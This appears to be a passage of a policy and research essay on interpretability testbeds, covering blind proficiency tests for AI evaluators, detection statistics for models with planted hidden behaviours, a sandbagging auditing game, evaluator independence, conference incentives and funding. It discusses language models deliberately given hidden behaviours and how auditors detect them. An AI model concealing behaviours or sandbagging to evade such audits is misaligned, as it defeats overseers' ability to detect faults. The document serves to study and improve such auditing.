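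Medical and chemical laboratories have long done this through proficiency testing. A provider prepares samples whose contents it knows, such as blood with a set amount of glucose, and sends them to many laboratories without the answers. Each laboratory analyses the samples and reports back by a deadline. For a measured quantity, the provider often calculates

z = (reported value − true value) / σ,

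where σ is the amount of variation it considers acceptable. A score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and one beyond 3 in either direction is a failure. If the true glucose level is 5.0 units, σ is 0.2 and a laboratory reports 5.5, then z = 2.5, which is a warning.

US rules require medical laboratories to be checked on five samples three times a year for most regulated tests, and a laboratory usually has to get at least four right. A laboratory that fails repeatedly can lose the right to perform the test. Staff must treat the samples as they would a patient's, because extra care would make the results a poor guide to everyday work. They may not compare results with other laboratories before the deadline or send the samples elsewhere.

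In an interpretability version, the holder would send each evaluator a mixture of planted and clean models. The evaluator would say which models had a hidden behaviour and describe it, using its normal staff, tools and working time. The clean models would need a similar amount of harmless fine-tuning, since otherwise an evaluator could identify the planted ones by looking for signs of fine-tuning. The holder would need to vary the training recipe across the planted models, because AuditBench's results changed so much with the recipe. It would also need new models for every round.

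It would also need far more than five. Suppose that finding 90% of planted behaviours is good enough and finding 70% is not. If the evaluator finds each behaviour with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of finding at least *c* out of *n* is

P(pass) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) · *p*ᵏ · (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = *c* to *n*,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* models from *n*.

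| Planted models | Finds needed to pass | Chance that a 90% detector passes | Chance that a 70% detector passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 92% | 53% |
| 10 | 8 | 93% | 38% |
| 20 | 17 | 87% | 11% |
| 40 | 34 | 90% | 2% |

The weak detector passes more often than not when the test has five planted models. It almost never passes with 40, while the good detector still passes nine times in ten.

An evaluator could find all 40 behaviours by calling every model suspicious, so the test also needs clean models. With 40 of them and a limit of six false alarms, the arithmetic is the same as for detection. An evaluator that wrongly flags 10% of clean models passes this part about 90% of the time, and one that flags 30% passes about 2% of the time. A full test therefore takes about 80 models. An evaluator with a 90% chance of passing each part would pass both about 81% of the time, so the holder should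 allow a second attempt on new models. The planted behaviours must also differ from one another, because 40 models sharing only four behaviours would provide much less information than the table's figures require.

Building 80 models is realistic, given that AuditBench has 56. Finding the human time to audit them would be harder. At the pace of the UK institute's sandbagging game, auditing 80 models would take one person about two years. Automated tools could be tested on the full set in one round, but human teams would have to spread the test over several years, or more than five at the medical rate of 15 samples a year.

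Nobody appears to have run a regular scheme like this for AI evaluators. The UK game came close, but it used only five models and one team. Anthropic ran its own auditing exercises, which were also one-offs. None of these exercises involved sending the same blind models to several independent evaluators. The UK result is a good reason to try such a scheme, because a capable team with plenty of time did no better than guessing.

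In a scheme run by the evaluators' own circle, people with the same outlook may plant the behaviours they already know how to look for, and blind scoring can't correct that. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that many of the Forum's members share donors, board members and former employers, and belong to a network that grew with money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, also reports doubts about the field's independence and the state of its science.

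The AI Evaluator Forum partly answers this criticism in its letter by asking companies to use several evaluators with differing viewpoints and let them publish their disagreements. For proficiency tests, the holder could commission some of the models from outside the AI safety field, for example from security laboratories like those that built TrojAI's models.

### Whether anyone would act on a bad score

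AI evaluators need no permission to test, unlike medical laboratories, which can lose theirs if they keep failing. Companies can also ignore what AI evaluators find. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined 449 evaluation reports from governments, universities and evaluation organisations. Companies gave no specific and proportionate public response to 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk. A response counted only if the company took a concrete step, such as adding a safeguard, and publicly attributed it to the finding. Companies may have fixed some problems without announcing it, so the figure measures public accountability better than it measures safety. Governments did little more, with some effect on policy found for 40 of 211 adverse findings and binding action in only one case.

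Even if companies ignored a testbed's scores, researchers could use them to decide which methods to abandon. But companies rely on interpretability in their own audits, and nothing would oblige them to drop a method that scored badly or to stop hiring an evaluator that failed a blind test.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators. Such a body could make accreditation depend on a blind test and pay for the test models from the budget that funds evaluators. Evaluators would then no longer depend for income on the companies they assess, and those that failed the test would lose work.

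## How venues, funders and deadlines shape who builds

An accreditation body could make evaluators take a blind test, but somebody would still have to train new models for it every year. Few researchers would choose that job, because careers in machine learning depend mostly on new papers.

Researchers who invent a method get a paper, citations and occasionally a company. Building a testbed can be nearly as rewarding, since every team that uses it cites it. Researchers who run a neutral comparison get one paper and may annoy the inventors of the methods that did badly, some of whom may review the researchers' next submission. Maintaining a testbed brings almost nothing, because the teams that use it get the credit for new results.

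Suppose maintaining a testbed takes one team four weeks a year and saves 20 teams, including the maintainer's own, one week each. The field saves 20 weeks, but the maintainer's team saves only one, so it loses three weeks a year overall. Neutral comparisons have the same problem, because one team does the work and everybody can use the result.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) argues that checking parts of other people's interpretability papers takes time and money and earns little prestige, while deadlines push researchers towards new work. *The Case for Model Science* (Biecek, Longo and colleagues, 2026) argues that top benchmark scores remain the main signal of progress in AI research in general, so interest in studying a model drops sharply once a newer one beats it, even if people still use the old one widely. Both papers argue from experience,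 and neither measures the effect.

Even critics of benchmarks ask little of maintainers. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) scored 24 AI benchmarks against 46 criteria, only three of which concerned maintenance: whether someone had checked within the past year that the code worked, whether users could send feedback, and whether the benchmark listed a contact person. A testbed that needs new planted models after every round could meet all three criteria even if nobody supplied those models, and it would then be useless as a private test.

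### Publishing a testbed without a method

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest in machine learning, opened a separate track for datasets and benchmarks in 2021 and renamed it the Evaluations & Datasets track in 2026. Under the 2026 call for papers, submissions need not introduce a new model or outperform earlier work. Under the track's reviewing guidelines, exposing the failures of existing methods counts as original work. A team can therefore publish a testbed, or an audit of someone else's, without inventing a method.

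Papers submitted to the NeurIPS datasets and benchmarks track also seem to have a fair chance of acceptance. NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025) gives an acceptance rate of 25.3% for the track in 2024, against 25.8% for the main programme. But in a survey of the 2025 track, NeurIPS found that 84% of accepted papers introduced new datasets. It has since widened the track's scope to attract more papers that criticise or redesign existing tests, partly because disagreements between researchers often come from how they designed their evaluations.

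The track's rules favour public answers. NeurIPS (2026) lets authors keep a private hold-out set, but the part they release must be the paper's main contribution. They may restrict access to data only in exceptional cases, such as sensitive medical records. A testbed whose value lies mainly in its secret models would therefore fit poorly. A builder could comply by publishing the generator with a first set of models and keeping later sets private.

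Since 2026, NeurIPS has required benchmark papers to be anonymous during review. This reduces favouritism, but it also hides whether the authors invented the method their paper ranks first. Reviewers can see this conflict of interest when a paper introduces the winning method, as RAVEL did, but not when an author had co-invented it earlier, as an InterpBench author had with ACDC. The mandatory checks for benchmark papers cover anonymity, code and data, but not these ties. NeurIPS could easily fix this by asking authors to tell the track's chairs, in confidence, which of the scored methods they helped invent.

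Reviewers may also miss errors in the answer key. The 2025 chairs observed that dataset papers are less often "technically incorrect" than methods papers. That is plausible for a collection of photographs, but the builders of a planted circuit can be wrong about what their model computes. Of the 155 reviewers who answered the 2025 survey, 11% had judged datasets from the paper alone.

### Two accepted papers that disagreed

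Peer review also failed to catch the contradiction over tiny networks trained on group operations. The two conflicting papers, from 2023 and 2024, both passed it. A third paper reconciled them in 2025 and showed that the two teams' experimental methods had made their results impossible to compare directly. Lan and colleagues use this case to argue for a separate system of auditing.

The correction took about two years, and it came from a team that had a new framework to publish, which covered both explanations. A team that had only rerun the two experiments and reported the conflict would probably have found it harder to get credit.

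Lan and colleagues propose a website where researchers could post replications, negative results and unfinished experiments at any time. Contributors would build a public record of reviews and small corrections, much as programmers do on GitHub. The community would then turn recurring lessons into guidelines. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the site would depend on active users it does not yet have. Six of the seven authors list the AI company Martian as an affiliation.

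Conferences have started to offer more conventional credit. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC) began in 2018 and became an official NeurIPS track in 2026. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* acknowledges that the usual novelty standard doesn't reward reproductions, and promises to value failed reproductions as much as successful ones. Authors must first publish in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal whose reviewers judge whether the evidence supports the claims, without requiring a novel method.

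MLRC (2026) lists 16 accepted papers, while the datasets track accepted about 460 of 1,820 submissions in 2024. Reproductions also don't appear in the conference's own proceedings, which may matter to a researcher looking for a job. However, NeurIPS (2026) gave conference slots to another 64 TMLR papers through its journal track, so a good neutral comparison has a second way to reach the same audience.

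NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* limits the reproducibility track to studies of work published since 2025. This limit suits testbeds poorly, because they deserve more checking the longer people rely on them. The track allows studies of AxBench and MIB but excludes studies of RAVEL and InterpBench, which appeared in 2024, even though newer benchmarks still use RAVEL's scoring rule.

Some researchers proposed in 2025 that machine-learning conferences open a track for refutations and critiques, and the reproducibility track partly serves that purpose. Criticism without new experiments is less likely to be accepted. NeurIPS (2025) accepted 40 of 496 papers, about 8%, in its first track for position papers.

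### Running the same test again

CASP is valuable partly because it has set the same kind of problem for three decades. That would be harder at NeurIPS, which instructs its competition reviewers to ask whether a proposal differs meaningfully from earlier editions and lists limited novelty as a common concern. For workshops, NeurIPS (2026) also included originality among its criteria and accepted 102 of 454 valid proposals, so organisers can't count on a place every year. BlackboxNLP, which runs at other conferences, replaced its MIB competition with a different challenge after one round.

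A testbed could satisfy both needs by keeping its rules and metric while changing the models. To make scores comparable across years, the holder would rerun last year's winning method on this year's models. If the method scored 70% on 100 models last year and 60% on 100 new ones, the new set might be harder. But the standard error of that difference is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 100 + 0.60 × 0.40 / 100) ≈ 0.067,

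or nearly seven points, so the drop could easily be chance. Rerunning several old methods would help to separate a harder set from one that merely suits a particular method badly.

Competition organisers can wait more than a year to learn whether they will have a paper in the NeurIPS proceedings. NeurIPS took competition proposals until 15 May 2026 and expected the contests to finish by the end of October. Organisers who want a proceedings paper must then submit it to the following year's Evaluations & Datasets track, which may reject it. If the calendar stays the same, they will get a decision in late September 2027, about 16 months after proposing the competition. A volume dedicated to NeurIPS competitions guarantees acceptance after a light review, though it probably carries less prestige. NeurIPS selected 16 competitions for 2026, including the AIMO Interpretability Challenge.

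### How much time agents save

AI companies release new models far more often than once every 16 months. Builders inside a company can start work before a release, but outsiders have to wait for someone to publish suitable weights. TrojAI's first round on large language models came 14 months after LLaMA's release.

Independence adds further delay, because a separate holder needs documentation from the builder and outside entrants need time to learn the rules. The *Call For Competition Proposals* from the International Joint Conference on Neural Networks (IJCNN) recommends running a contest for three to four months and warns that organisers may need a trial run first. A company team that scores its own methods on a testbed it built can skip all these steps.

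Some of this delay does little harm. Biecek and colleagues give the example of induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of a word and copy what came after it. Researchers found them in GPT-2, and they remain relevant to understanding GPT-4, while the benchmarks GPT-2 mastered in 2019 are of little use now. Researchers can still use a testbed on an old model to rule out a bad method, but not to establish that a good one works on the newest systems, which is what companies and regulators most need to know.

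AI agents can shorten some stages much more than others. If they speed up a share *f* of a project by a factor *s*, the whole project becomes

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

times faster. Take an invented project that lasts a year, half of it spent on design and engineering. Making that half ten times faster makes the whole project only 1.8 times faster. Automating the scored runs as well would save more, but only if entrants already have finished programs to submit.

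| Months spent on | Without agents | Agents do the engineering | Agents also run finished entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and engineering | 6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Outside entries | 4 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Checking by people | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 12 | 6.6 | 3.1 |

In the last column, people's checking takes about two thirds of the time.

A mass experiment in 2026 supports the idea that checking becomes the bottleneck. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that 1,221 participants used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers from ICML, another large machine-learning conference, in 19 days. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one false or contested claim in 23%. It counted 266 papers, or 12%, as fully reproduced. *Reproducing ICML 2026*, Hugging Face's guide for the agents, notes that the work is hard partly because many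 AI papers come without code.

This is a lot of checking for less than three weeks, but independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, about 11% of the total. The share was probably higher among papers that several teams examined, since a conflict requires at least two teams. Agents have made a first check easier, but someone still has to work out who was right in each case.

Testbeds with ground truth suit agents better than ordinary papers do, because many disagreements can be settled automatically by checking the answer key. AuditBench's 11,648 agent runs would have been impractical with human auditors. Agents can't speed up every stage, though, because NeurIPS bars reviewers in the Evaluations & Datasets track from using language models or agents.

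Doing the work in two stages could ease the trade-off between speed and independence. A company could release a testbed quickly, and an outside holder could later use the same recipe to plant new behaviours and rerun the comparison. Researchers would have a provisional result within weeks and an independent one some months later. An outside holder could do this now with AuditBench, whose training data and code are public.

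### Whether it is too early for a standard score

Some researchers doubt that interpretability is ready for a standard test. In most of machine learning, benchmarks expose bad ideas quickly enough that researchers can make progress even with weak statistics. Interpretability has no equivalent score for whether someone has understood a network. Several techniques, including saliency maps (which highlight the parts of an input that seem to matter) and sparse autoencoders, attracted great enthusiasm before studies found serious faults in them. Sceptics fear that researchers would treat a testbed score like any other benchmark and stop asking how they might be fooling themselves. They suggest borrowing research habits from physics or neuroscience instead.

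A natural reply is to test methods on systems whose workings are already known. Researchers applied standard neuroscience techniques to a simple microprocessor, whose design engineers understand completely. The techniques produced plausible accounts that missed how the chip works, and the researchers could tell only because they already knew the answer. InterpBench was based on a similar idea. Knowing the ground truth reduces the many possible doubts about a method to whether the test model is realistic enough.

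If a builder trains a testbed model realistically, nobody can be sure that it learned the intended algorithm. If the builder instead forces it to learn that algorithm, the training may make it unlike ordinary models. A sceptic can therefore welcome testbeds and still refuse to treat a higher score as proof of progress. Sceptics and supporters agree that known answers are useful, and disagree mainly about how far to trust the scores.

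The evidence on that narrower point favours the sceptics. AuditBench's ranking of tools changed with the training recipe, and in MIB the methods with the best faithfulness scores were not always the best at finding a planted circuit. If funders and conferences had adopted either MIB's faithfulness scores or a single training recipe as the official standard, they would have steered researchers towards the methods that standard favoured. The same evidence supports building more testbeds, since nobody would have noticed these differences in ranking without testbeds.

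A safer standard might specify what an explanation must achieve and let researchers choose its form. Some researchers argue that interpretability should become a way of evaluating models. It could trace a fault to its cause, catch a correct answer that comes from a faulty mechanism, or predict a failure before it happens. Its claims would then have to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Pando already tests prediction, but a program that didn't use the models' internals predicted almost as well as the best tool, so good prediction alone doesn't show that a method has found the mechanism.

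Lan and colleagues want any guidelines to set only minimum requirements and to stay open to revision. Their examples include running a method on random networks to check that it finds nothing, and reporting results on full or random samples of data instead of hand-picked cases. Rules like these would apply equally to sparse autoencoders and to methods not yet invented, so a conference could adopt them now with little risk of steering the field.

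### Paying for the tenth year

Money is available for testbeds, mostly as project grants. In 2025 Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million for technical AI safety research in a single call and listed interpretability benchmarks among its topics. The same year, the UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project with £15 million and grants of up to £1 million. Such grants are easier to seek for building a testbed than for maintaining one, because a maintainer has less new work to promise. MIB, for example, had many funders but no budget of its own.

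Upkeep would be cheap by these standards. Suppose a testbed needs one engineer at $200,000 a year, including overheads, and $50,000 a year of computing. Ten years would cost $2.5 million, about 6% of Open Philanthropy's 2025 call. The computing figure is a guess and would rise quickly if the holder planted behaviours in very large models. Funders would find it harder to commit for ten years to a field whose methods may change completely in two than to find the money.

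A funder could handle that uncertainty by paying for one round at a time and renewing the grant only if the holder trains new models, publishes the retired ones with their answers, and reports every score. Renewal should not depend on whether any method did well. Prizes can't replace this kind of grant, because they pay entrants rather than the holder. The AIMO Interpretability Challenge's $500 prizes would not pay anyone to keep its test running, and neither would much larger ones.

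Of the proposed remedies, giving a type of work its own place at a major conference has the best evidence. Submissions to the NeurIPS datasets track grew from 987 in 2023 to 1,995 in 2025. Machine learning as a whole was also growing, so the track doesn't explain all of the increase, but researchers clearly submit more of a type of work when a venue makes room for it. The track mostly rewarded new datasets, so researchers mostly submitted those. The reproducibility track may similarly encourage neutral comparisons, which Buchka and colleagues found so informative in biology, though it had only 16 papers in its first year.

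There is less evidence for stricter competition rules, but they are easy to try. IJCNN bars organisers and the students they directly advise from entering their own competitions, and strongly recommends a hidden final test set. The 2025 BlackboxNLP contest would have broken the rule on entries, because two of its organisers helped write a competing entry. Since a contest in this field may attract only four teams, letting organisers enter without being ranked is a reasonable compromise.

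The *Call for Competitions* of the International Conference on Document Analysis and Recognition (ICDAR) requires organisers to release the training data and ground truth after a contest and to provide a way to score new methods on a test set, for example through an evaluation server. Interpretability venues could copy this rule, but somebody would have to maintain a server with a private test set long after the workshop. A venue could therefore ask organisers to name that person and the source of their salary before it accepts the competition.
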